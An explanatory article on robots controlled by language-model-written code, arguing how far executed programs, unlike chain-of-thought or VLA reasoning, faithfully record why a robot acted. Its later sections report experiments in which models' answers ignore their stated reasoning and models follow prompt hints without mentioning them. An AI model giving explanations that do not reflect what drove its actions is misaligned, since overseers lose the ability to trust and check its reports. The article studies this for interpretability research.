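# Executed robot code as a faithful record, compared with chain-of-thought explanations

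## How a language model controls a robot by writing code

Code-as-policy is a way of controlling a robot in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, responds to a request by writing a short program, and the robot moves as the program runs. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns sensor readings into the next movement, and here the policy is the program. People can later read the same program that ran, which helps them account for the robot's behaviour. Language models also explain decisions in ordinary prose, but these explanations can differ from whatever produced the decisions.

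### From request to movement

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the design its name. The team, working at Google, found that language models that could already write small Python functions from a one-line description could also write robot programs with no further training. The model's input, or prompt, contains hints and examples. The hints are import lines that name the functions available on the robot. Each example is an instruction written as a code comment, followed by the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the text with code.

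These ready-made functions are usually called primitives. Some describe the scene. On the kitchen robot in *Code as Policies*, `get_obj_pos` returns the position of a named object, which an object-detection network works out from camera images. Others move the robot, such as `pick_obj`, which grasps a named object, and `place_at_obj`, which puts it down on another. Engineers build the primitives beforehand and give the model little more than their names and a few examples of their use. The robot's success depends a good deal on how much the primitives do. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *CaP-X* that success fell across 12 models as they replaced high-level primitives with lower-level ones.

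Once the model has written its program, a filter rejects any code that contains import statements, names beginning with two underscores, or calls to Python's `exec` and `eval` functions. The system itself then passes the code to `exec`, along with a dictionary of the functions the program may call and an empty dictionary for the variables it creates. The Python interpreter then runs the program. If the robot is asked to move right until it sees an apple, for example, the program is a two-line loop that sets the sideways velocity to 0.1 as long as `detect_object("apple")` returns false. The interpreter calls the detector again on every pass, and the loop ends when the detector finds an apple. The language model takes no part in any of this. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways of dividing the work, likewise describes the original design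 as one in which the code, rather than the model, determines what happens next at run time.

A program may also call a function that isn't defined yet. The system then finds the missing function and prompts the model again to write it, so one finished program can contain the output of several model calls.

Much of the program is not specified in the request. After the apple instruction, Liang and colleagues asked for the same thing "again but faster, to the left, and with a banana". The model wrote a new loop that targeted a banana, reversed the direction and doubled the speed to 0.2, although the user had never specified a speed.

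Running code can also give more accurate answers than reasoning in words. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, program or action. Liang and colleagues asked a model 51 questions about the positions of blocks and bowls. It got 35% right when it had to answer at once, 58% with chain of thought, and 98% when it wrote code for Python to run. Chain of thought failed on precise, multi-step arithmetic, which the interpreter handled when the model wrote code. The experiment measured accuracy, so it leaves open whether the code or the chain of thought reflects how the model arrived at it.

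Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a program can react only to what the perception functions can describe, and that they could not tell in advance whether a given program would be correct. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Google's announcement of the work, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that unchecked programs might cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware, and suggested building safety limits into the primitives.

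As of late 2026, the method works well in some settings and very badly in others. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports success rates from 2.7% to 73.3% for nine agent configurations on 25 simulated tasks. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) used a coding agent, a model that writes a program, sees the result of running it, and revises it. The finished programs, run without the agent, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on real robots. Systems that keep the model in control during the task are a strong alternative. In simulation, Ge and colleagues got 24% success with programs written in advance and 56% when the same two models chose the next step after every tool call. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, reports 85.6% success on a 120-task simulated benchmark with a model that commands the arm throughout.

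In the rival design, a log of commands still shows what the robot was told to do at each step, but it doesn't show the rule for choosing one command over another. That rule is inside the model, whereas a program written beforehand includes it as an `if` or a `while` statement.

### Robots whose movements come from a network

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without writing a program. *RT-2* (2023) described how to make one by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Each movement is represented as text tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. OpenVLA, an open-source model of this type, divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and outputs seven tokens at a time. A reader can work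 out from those tokens where the arm will go next, but not why.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write text before each movement. The network restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask, gives a short command such as "move left", and notes the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. It then outputs the movement tokens. This embodied reasoning raised success on tests with unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions by 28 percentage points. It also gave people text to read when the robot failed.

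The explanations used for training, though, were written after the movements were known. Zawalski and colleagues took existing robot recordings, computed which way the arm had moved, and had a large language model write a plan and a brief explanation to fit. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) calls annotating recorded movements with other models a typical way to obtain such data. When the network controls a robot, it writes the reasoning first, so the reasoning may still affect the movement. But training rewarded text that fits the movement, whether or not the movement depends on the text.

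Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the difficulty in one line of notation. Let $o$ be what the robot observes, $z$ the reasoning text and $a$ the action. The network then works as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

The first factor is the chance of writing a given text in a given scene. The second is the chance of a given action, which depends on both $o$ and $z$. The camera image can therefore affect the movement either through the text or directly, and a network can use the direct route while still writing sensible text. A robot program has no such direct route outside its primitives, because sensor readings enter it only where a line of code reads them.

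Foutter and colleagues separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action. The 28-point gain is evidence only of functional reasoning. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a VLA's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Measuring this gap is useful, but a small gap does not show that the reasoning is faithful in the sense above, because a plan can match the outcome without having produced it.

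### The cup program

The following program is an invented example. It uses `pick_obj` and `place_at_obj` from the kitchen robot in *Code as Policies*, along with two imaginary primitives. `find_objects` lists the objects of a given kind that the cameras detect, and `distance_to_person` gives the distance in metres from an object to the nearest person.

```python
# put the cups in the sink.
for cup in find_objects("cup"):
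    if distance_to_person(cup) < 0.5:
        continue
    pick_obj(cup)
    place_at_obj("sink")
```

The comment is the user's request, and the model wrote the rest. The `continue` statement makes Python move on to the next item, so the robot skips any cup less than half a metre from a person.

Suppose the kitchen holds three cups and one person sitting at the table. The first cup is on the counter, and `distance_to_person` returns 2.1. That is not below 0.5, so the interpreter runs the next two lines and the arm carries the cup to the sink. For the second cup, next to the person's hand, the function returns 0.3, so `continue` sends the interpreter back to the top of the loop before `pick_obj` runs, and the cup stays on the table. The third cup is 0.9 m away, so the arm puts it in the sink too.

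Anyone who has the program and the readings can tell exactly why that cup stayed on the table. Its measured distance was 0.3 m, below the threshold of 0.5 m, and with a reading of 0.6 m the same code would have moved it. The readings are needed because the cup would also have stayed if the cameras had failed to detect it, in which case it would never have reached the test, or if they had placed it at 0.4 m when it was really 0.7 m away. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems built around model-written code. They write that raw perception, the physical state of the world, human intent and the model's internal reasoning are not themselves code, even when code acts on them.

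Suppose the person asks the robot why it left the cup. The model can answer in code if its primitives include one that speaks. In *Code as Policies*, the instruction "tell me why you stopped moving" led the model to write `robot.say("I stopped moving because I saw a banana.")`, which agrees with the loop that ran before it. For the cup, a model might write a line that makes the robot say it left the cup because someone was using it. That explanation would not match the program, which measures distance and has no test for whether anyone is using the cup. The robot would say it anyway, because the words inside the quotation marks are free text, like any other explanation a model writes, and execution guarantees only that the loudspeaker plays them.

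### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most people would accept the sentence about someone using the cup. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than having no explanation at all.

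Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's ratings of explanations nor improvements in their work can show that the explanations are faithful. Ratings measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People's work can also improve when the explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer.

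They are just as wary of methods considered interpretable by design. They write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives different weights to different words in a network's input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this.

Liang and colleagues make the same type of claim about code-as-policy, calling their robot policies interpretable because they consist of code. The claim is well supported for the robot's movements, because the program selects them, though the formal version of this argument needs some conditions. But the program is an output of the language model, and running it doesn't show how the model came to write it. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather than declare it present or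 absent, and an explanation may be adequate for some tasks or inputs but not for others. How faithful a robot program is depends largely on whether it is meant to explain the robot's movements or how the model wrote the code.

### Three questions about six lines

The cup program makes the robot move every detected cup to the sink except those with a measured distance below 0.5 m. A reader can see this directly in the code, provided the primitives do what their names suggest. The code also shows, perhaps to the user's surprise, that the program checks the distance only once per cup, before the arm moves. A person who walks up a moment later therefore has no protection unless `pick_obj` has its own safeguard.

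Nobody asked for the 0.5 m rule in the program. The model may have added it to keep the arm away from people, or because it assumed that a cup near someone is still in use. It may also have copied the pattern from an example in its prompt. The six lines of code are consistent with all three explanations. A comment beside the rule could give a reason, but someone would still have to establish whether the comment was faithful to the model's reasoning.

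The program on file doesn't show what the model would have written if the request had said "quickly". In *Code as Policies*, the word "faster" led the model to double a speed. Here, "quickly" might leave the program unchanged, cut the threshold to 0.2 m, or remove the check altogether, and either of the last two would matter a great deal to the person at the table. Liang and colleagues set their model to always pick the most likely next token, so for their system there is a definite answer, but finding it requires sending the model the altered request.

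## The argument that executed code is faithful by construction

An explanation is faithful by construction when the system's design guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. The argument that code-as-policy satisfies this definition can be written in two lines of notation, but it assumes conditions that a real robot may not meet.

### The argument in symbols

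Let $P$ be the text of the program, $L$ the software that executes it, including the primitives and the Python interpreter, and $s_{1:t}$ the sensor readings up to step $t$. The command that the robot receives at step $t$ is then

$$a_t = \mathrm{Exec}(P, L, s_{1:t}).$$

Exec stands for running the program. The notation is close to that of Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, who write EXEC for the actions that a program produces. Neither the request $r$ nor the language model $M$ appears on the right-hand side. Both had their effect earlier, when the model wrote $P$. Given the program, the libraries and the readings, they make no further difference:

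$$p(a_t \mid P, L, s_{1:t}, r, M) = p(a_t \mid P, L, s_{1:t}).$$

The request therefore affects the arm only through the program. This makes the program a mediator, an intermediate step through which an input has its effect. The cup program includes the request as a comment, but Python ignores comments when it runs the file.

Anyone can check this with an intervention, which means changing one step while holding the rest fixed. Suppose an engineer replaces 0.5 with 0.2 in the cup program and leaves the request, the kitchen and the primitives alone. The cup at 0.3 m now passes the test, and the arm takes it from beside the person's hand. Whatever its reason for choosing 0.5, the model can't restore the old behaviour through that reason. The robot's movements change what its cameras see, so the claim holds only one step at a time. The new text, applied to whatever readings then arrive, determines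 the next command.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses the same idea to define faithful reasoning in a neural network. The network receives a problem, writes an intermediate expression, and then writes a solution. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the intermediate expression. In perfect skip-step reasoning, the network ignores that expression, and the solution depends only on the problem. Both can produce the same correct text, so a reader can't tell from the text which occurred. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a robot program, because the interpreter works only from the program.

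### Where the observation goes in a VLA

Foutter and colleagues, whose notation includes a direct route from the camera image to a VLA's movement, also describe what a design without that route would look like. Their example is a driving model that writes its reasoning in three stages: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the next manoeuvre ($z_2$), and a short command such as "lane keeping" or "turn right" ($z_3$). It then outputs a trajectory $a$. For $K$ stages, a faithful model would work as a chain:

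$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\; p(a \mid z_K).$$

Only the first stage takes the observation $o$ as input. Every later stage depends only on the stage before it, and the trajectory depends only on the last stage.

Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if its stages really mediate the computation of the action. They define this by what happens when someone overwrites stage $k$ with a different text $z_k'$:

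$$\Pr\big(a \mid o, z_{<k}, do(z_k \leftarrow z_k')\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K} \Pr(z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K \mid z_k')\,\Pr(a \mid z_K).$$

The symbol $do$ marks text that someone has overwritten, rather than text the model wrote itself. The left-hand side is the probability of an action after the overwriting, given the scene and the unchanged earlier stages. It must equal the right-hand side, which sums over all the ways the model could write the remaining stages. On that side, the model writes them from the new text alone and the action depends only on the last stage, so neither the scene nor the earlier stages appear. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the camera still shows the road that led the model to keep its lane.

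Text can be consistent without meeting this definition. Foutter and colleagues list five pairs to check for consistency, such as the description with the scene and the trajectory with the justification. A mechanistically faithful model would pass every check, but so could a model that computes the trajectory without using the text and separately writes a matching explanation. People still rely on such text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems based central claims on the idea that it shows how the model works.

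Taken literally, the definition excludes robot code too. The cup program calls `distance_to_person` in the middle of the run, so an observation affects the outcome after the text is complete. But unlike in a VLA, each of these calls is visible in the text. If the record includes the values that the calls returned, it determines the sequence of later calls without another look at the kitchen. The proper counterpart of a faithful reasoning text is therefore the program together with its logged readings.

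### Solvers that run what a model writes

The argument developed in research on question answering. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the task into two stages. In the Translation stage, a language model turns a question into a mixture of comments and formal code. In the Problem Solving stage, deterministic software runs the code to get the answer. In an early version of the abstract, they called this a "faithful-by-construction framework".

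One of their tasks is robot planning. A user has spilled a coke and asks the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model writes a goal in a planning language: the coke should be at the trash and a sponge should be with the user. A planner then finds eight steps that reach this goal, from `find(coke)` to `put(sponge)`. Anyone can verify that the steps follow from the goal, but the model chose the sponge. Another example asks whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes a density of 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and a logic engine compares them. The comparison is certainly correct, but the model supplied the 0.75, as it did the half metre in the cup program, and running the code doesn't show where that number came from.

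Lyu and colleagues guarantee faithfulness only for the Problem Solving stage and call Translation "still opaque". In their main experiments, they also don't constrain how the comments relate to the code, so a comment can describe something that the code doesn't do.

They also distinguish faithfulness from correctness. They asked crowd workers to check reasoning that had led to correct answers. The workers judged only 66.7% of it fully correct on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with over 90% on robot planning. In one case the system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India among the countries in Pakistan. This reasoning was faithful but wrong, and a reader could spot the error because the reasoning was written out.

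Accuracy also does not show whether the guarantee is in place. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the language model predict answers itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on school mathematics problems but rose by 2.9 points on robot planning. The model could evidently turn a goal into a plan without the solver. Such a plan might be just as good, but nothing would ensure that it came from the written goal.

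Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, built a similar system for logic puzzles but stated its guarantee differently, writing that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". This treats two properties as one: whether the formulation shows how the solver reached its answer, and whether it correctly represents the puzzle. If the model mistranslates a puzzle, the solver still derives its answer from the mistranslated text, and the text still shows how, but it no longer represents the puzzle that the user asked about.

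LOGIC-LM tries to repair bad translations by returning the solver's error messages to the model, which revises until the errors stop or it runs out of attempts. This helps with formulas that the solver can't run, but not with formulas that run and say the wrong thing. In one puzzle, a blue book is to the right of a yellow book, correctly translated as `blue_book > yellow_book`. Reversing the sign leaves a valid formula, which gives the solver no error to report. A robot program with the wrong threshold also runs without errors. LOGIC-LM sometimes uses a language model to put the solver's result back into prose, and the guarantee doesn't cover that prose or what a robot says about a cup.

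### Models that serve as their own explanation

Rudin (2018) makes a broader case for this type of design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticizes the practice of training a second, simpler model to explain one that nobody can understand. She argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell when it is wrong.

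Matching a model's outputs doesn't make an explanation faithful either. Rudin considers a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions, which would wrongly suggest that the first model used race. She recommends models that people can read directly, which supply explanations "faithful to what the model actually computes". One of her models has three if-then rules based on factors such as age and prior offences. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that requires more than 130 factors.

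The cup program is a rule of this kind that controls a robot arm, and researchers have made Rudin's claim for programs that control agents. Trivedi and colleagues built LEAPS, which searches for programs that steer a simulated agent around a grid, written in a small language with `if`, `while` and `repeat`. They describe these programs as human-readable and interpretable, unlike neural network policies. In *Encore*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study human demonstrations, write a robot program, test it and then freeze it. They contrast this with methods that produce a network whose behaviour "cannot be read, audited, or edited".

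Both claims follow from the argument above if "interpretable" means that the text determines what the agent does. That people can understand the text is a separate claim, and the programs differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. LEAPS trained on programs that averaged 17.9 tokens and had at most 44, in a world with five actions and five things to perceive. One of the Encore programs for opening a drawer is about 130 lines long, and much of it is geometry.

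### What has to hold on a real robot

The argument requires the stored text to be the text that ran. Kang and colleagues record a hash of each frozen program, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that later edits can be detected. But even an unaltered file can differ from what the machine executes.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a program can do things its source code does not show. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions for the machine. Thompson altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login command, it added a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He could then compile this version once, install the result, and delete the changes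 from the source. Every compiler it built from the clean source would still contain them, and the login command would remain compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson noted that an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode could be altered in the same way, and that changes at lower levels are harder to detect.

On a robot, the Python interpreter and the compiled code inside the primitives play the compiler's role. Such sabotage is unlikely in most kitchens. An outdated library is a much more common reason for the same text to produce different movements, which is why $L$ appears in the equation. If an engineer updates `distance_to_person` to measure from the hand instead of the torso, the robot will leave different cups on the table even though $P$ hasn't changed. A full record therefore has to identify the version of each library and include any functions the model wrote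 separately, along with any random numbers or clock times the program used, which act as readings.

The argument also assumes that nothing consults the model during the run. Kang and colleagues write that "the deployed policy makes no model calls". Yet their programs can call `vqa`, which sends a question about the camera image to a neural network, and on the real robot their cup-turning program used a vision-language model to check whether the cup had ended up upside down. The quotation is consistent with these calls if "model" means only the coding agent, but the calls still limit what the program's text explains. The network's reply is another reading whose effect on the next step is visible in the text, but the reason for the reply is as hidden as anything in a VLA. In the extreme case, a program that asked a network which cups to move and then moved them would have a perfectly faithful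 text that explained almost nothing.

### Whether the guarantee is trivial

A sceptic can accept all of this and still call it empty, because a VLA's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, are also exactly what runs. Given the weights, the software, the instruction, the camera images and any random numbers, the robot's movement doesn't depend on the training data or on what the engineers intended. If someone replaces the weights, the new ones determine the behaviour. By the argument for code, then, a file containing billions of numbers is a faithful explanation of the robot. Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model also implies that every system is a perfect explanation of itself.

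This objection defeats any claim that execution alone makes code special. The case for code also has to rest on people being able to read it, which nobody can do with the weights of a large network. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict version of this requirement called simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability in much the same way and limits the depth of its decision trees to preserve it. The cup program meets this requirement at the level of its own six lines, as the walk through the three cups showed.

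Longer programs may be too hard for a person to understand. Lipton argues that rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise doesn't count rule systems with too many rules as simulatable, though it does count a network with a single artificial neuron. So knowing that a robot runs on code doesn't establish that anyone can understand its behaviour. Executed code is guaranteed to be faithful at any length, but that guarantee becomes less useful to a reader as the program grows.

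How quickly it falls depends on what the reader wants to know. Lipton observes that a decision tree can be very large even when each case takes only a short path through it. The same is true of programs. An investigator with the logged readings from one accident has to follow only the lines that ran, but an inspector deciding whether to approve the robot has to consider every path, including those no one has yet seen it take.

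Lipton also describes a weaker standard, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The Encore drawer program partly meets it. One line accepts a grip if the gripper's width is between 0.008 and 0.035 m and its effort exceeds 1.0, which a robotics engineer could understand. A call that hands an image to a neural network can't be broken down this way. Fu, Yu and colleagues found that models succeeded more often with higher-level primitives, but these make programs shorter and easier to read partly by moving decisions where the reader can't see them.

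### Two senses of "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the robot leave the cup?" may want to know the cup's measured distance or why the model wrote the 0.5 m rule. The argument from execution supports only an answer about the distance.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering them would alter the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps, and the account must disclose every critical causal factor. The fourth requirement, soundness, concerns whether the reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness. The program does well as an account of why the cup stayed put, since reversing the `<` sign would have sent the cup to the sink, and no critical factor is missing once the libraries and readings are on file. But the same six lines are an incomplete account of why the model chose that rule, because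 they leave out whatever led the model to it.

Code that faithfully accounts for its output may still conceal what influenced the model that wrote it, as an example adapted from Barez and colleagues shows. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and its prompt contains a false hint that these add up to 32. The model may copy the 32 into its reasoning without mentioning the hint. If it writes `5 + 12 + 13` in Python, the interpreter returns 30 and the hint has no effect. But it could also write `perimeter = 32`. The interpreter would then return 32, and the program would faithfully account for that output without showing the hint's influence.

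Watching the robot doesn't help us learn the model's reasons either. Under the equation, the actions are independent of the request and the model once the program, libraries and readings are known. Independence is symmetric, so the actions then provide no further evidence about the model's reasons. If both wrote the same six lines, a model that wanted to protect the person and a model that copied the rule from an example would produce the same movements in any given kitchen.

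We can explain why some programs were written. LEAPS generates candidate programs, runs them, and keeps searching near those that earn the most reward, so it arrives at its final program because that program scored well. Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for understanding the process that produces a model, and he says that modern deep learning lacks it. Language models are products of deep learning, so a person can read all of the robot code one writes without understanding the process that produced it.

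One of the frozen Encore programs opens with a note justifying its code. The note says that the handle of the bottom drawer "cannot be engaged" because the robot's hand is too tall for the gap beneath it. The code below skips that drawer and opens the other two. The code is a reliable guide to what the robot did, and the program failed all 50 trials. But the note was wrong about the robot, because another program, written by an agent that had seen demonstrations, opened the same drawer in all 50 trials. The note may still be an honest report of why the agent wrote the code that way, since the agent had tried and failed to grip the handle many times. The evidence for that comes from the agent's history of attempts. Running the program adds no further evidence, because the note has no effect on how the program runs.

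Comparisons between code and chain of thought therefore need to specify what each is supposed to explain. A VLA's embodied reasoning and a robot program are both supposed to explain a movement, so they can be compared directly, and there is better reason to consider the program faithful if the conditions above are met. When a language model reasons in words before writing a program, that reasoning is supposed to explain why the model chose that program. Its faithfulness is uncertain, as with other chains of thought, but the program can't replace it because the program is what the reasoning is supposed to explain.

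## Experiments on whether stated reasoning drives behaviour

Editing a program that controls a robot changes the commands the robot receives. If a model's written reasoning controls its answer in the same way, editing the reasoning should change the answer. Researchers have tested this with language models and, more recently, with vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### Editing the structure behind an answer

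The closest test of the comparison is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). It uses tasks in which a model first fills in a structure, such as a checklist, and then gives a decision that follows from the structure by a fixed rule. In RiceChem, a chemistry-grading task, the checklist has six to eight weighted true-or-false entries about a student's answer, and the decision is the resulting score. Because the rule is fixed, every edited checklist has exactly one correct score.

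The other three tasks work the same way. In AVeriTeC, yes-or-no answers to sub-questions determine whether a claim is true. In TabFact, a database query determines whether a table supports a statement. In CRUXEval, a trace, which is a step-by-step record of a Python function's variables, determines what the function returns.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model wrote a structure and a decision. They then edited the structure, left the original question unchanged, and asked the model for the decision again. They corrected structures that were wrong, and in those that were right they inserted an error that implied a different decision.

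They scored the models in two ways. Let $S_i$ be the structure the model wrote for case $i$, $D_i$ its decision, and $R$ the fixed rule. Let $S_i'$ be the edited structure and $D_i'$ the decision the model gave after the edit. With $N$ cases in all,

$$F_{\mathrm{ID}} = \frac{\#\{i : D_i = R(S_i)\}}{N},$$

$$F_{\mathrm{Strong}} = \frac{\#\{i : D_i = R(S_i) \text{ and } D_i' = R(S_i')\}}{N}.$$

The symbol $\#$ counts the cases that meet the condition in braces. $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the share of cases in which the decision agrees with the model's own structure. $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ also requires the second decision to agree with the edited structure. The gap between the scores is the share of cases in which the first decision agreed with the model's structure but the second didn't follow the edit.

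Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 percentage points on every task except TabFact. Averaging their results for all 12 models gives 18 points on RiceChem and 24 on both AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. The average on TabFact is only 7 points, but the models' decisions there seldom agreed with their own queries in the first place.

The widest gap belongs to the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on CRUXEval. An invented function shows what the test asks of it:

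```python
def f(x):
    y = x * 2
    return y + 3
```

For an input of 4, the correct trace has `y` equal to 8, and the function returns 11. If the experimenters change the trace so that `y` equals 10, the last line implies 13. A model that relies on the trace will then answer 13, while a model that works from the function and its input will still answer 11. Qwen3-235B's original answers agreed with its traces in 74% of cases, but it also followed the edit in only 16% of all cases, or about 22% of those where it had looked consistent. The gap between the 74% and 16% rates was 58 points for this model, the largest Qwen model, compared with 13 points for the smallest.

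Somov and colleagues attribute this pattern to skill, since a model that can compute the function internally doesn't need the trace. The other tasks fit this explanation. On AVeriTeC, the models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and often kept their verdict when the checklist changed. On RiceChem, where they averaged only 27% without one, the strongest models had gaps of 6 to 13 points. Models relied least on the stated reasoning when they had another way to reach the answer, which suggests the problem is unlikely to fade as models improve.

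A model that sticks to 11 might be behaving sensibly, since the edited trace is false and nobody told the model to believe it. Somov and colleagues tested this by telling models that someone might have altered the structure and that it should take priority over the original question. With the most forceful wording, the strong score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC, so confusion about what to trust can't be the whole explanation.

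The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is the opposite of what a doctor or teacher needs when editing a checklist to fix a mistake. But a correction is possible only where the model got the structure wrong, and those cases may be harder.

Training made models more responsive to edits on some tasks. The experimenters trained models to prefer answers that followed an edited structure over answers that ignored it. The same Qwen model's strong score, which reflects this responsiveness, rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, it fell from 0.31 to 0.29, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%.

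### Handing the last step to a tool

In a second experiment, Somov and colleagues moved the fixed rule from the model to an external tool. The model had to copy its structure into a call to the tool, which then computed the decision. This division of labour is close to code-as-policy.

Across eight models and the same four tasks, most gaps fell below 0.03. On AVeriTeC, no model had a remaining gap above 0.03, although the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had started at 0.41. Some small models still had larger gaps. On RiceChem, the remaining gap was 0.26 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.18 for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon model, because both often failed to produce a correct call.

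Somov and colleagues give two explanations for the original gaps. They say the models generally found it hard to apply the rule without a tool. For CRUXEval, they argue that capable models were bypassing the trace and answering from the question, which the tool prevented. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the tool also applied the rule for the models.

The tool-based score also requires much less of the model. It checks whether the model passed the edited structure to the tool, and once it has, the right decision is guaranteed. A gap near zero therefore shows that the models could copy a checklist, but not that their own reasoning had become faithful.

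For robot code, however, the guarantee is the relevant part. The control system hands the program file to the interpreter, so no model has to copy it, and the failures of the small Gemma and Falcon models can't occur here. If an engineer changes 0.5 to 0.2 in the cup program, the interpreter will use the new value. A coding agent that is still revising the program could restore the old number, unless the program is frozen.

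The experiment also tested only open-weight models, 12 in all, and Somov and colleagues note that larger models might behave differently. They switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results don't cover models that write at length before answering. Most prose reasoning doesn't determine its conclusion by a fixed rule, so an edit to it may not have one correct consequence.

### Reasoning that matters in some tasks and not in others

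Written reasoning can still influence a model's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with reasoning written for a different one. The model gave the action that belonged to the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the experimenters cut the reasoning off, and gave the action that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The reasoning had less effect as the model came to favour one action more strongly.

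How much the text matters depends heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that its influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turned this approach into a graded measure. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and compare the model's confidence before and after:

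$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

LD is the margin by which the model scores the correct answer above the highest-scoring wrong one, scaled so that different models can be compared. The result is 100 if corrupting a step eliminates the margin and 0 if it makes no difference.

On school mathematics, a Llama and a DeepSeek model each scored above 96. On a set of logic problems, the Llama model scored 84.3 and the DeepSeek model 20.6. A Gemma model solved 99% of the same logic problems but scored −52.5, meaning its preference for the correct answer grew by about half when its reasoning was corrupted. Its answers didn't depend on its reasoning, though that reasoning might have looked impeccable to a reader. The models were small and each task had 100 problems, so the scores may not carry over to other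 systems.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Other experiments alter the question instead of the reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

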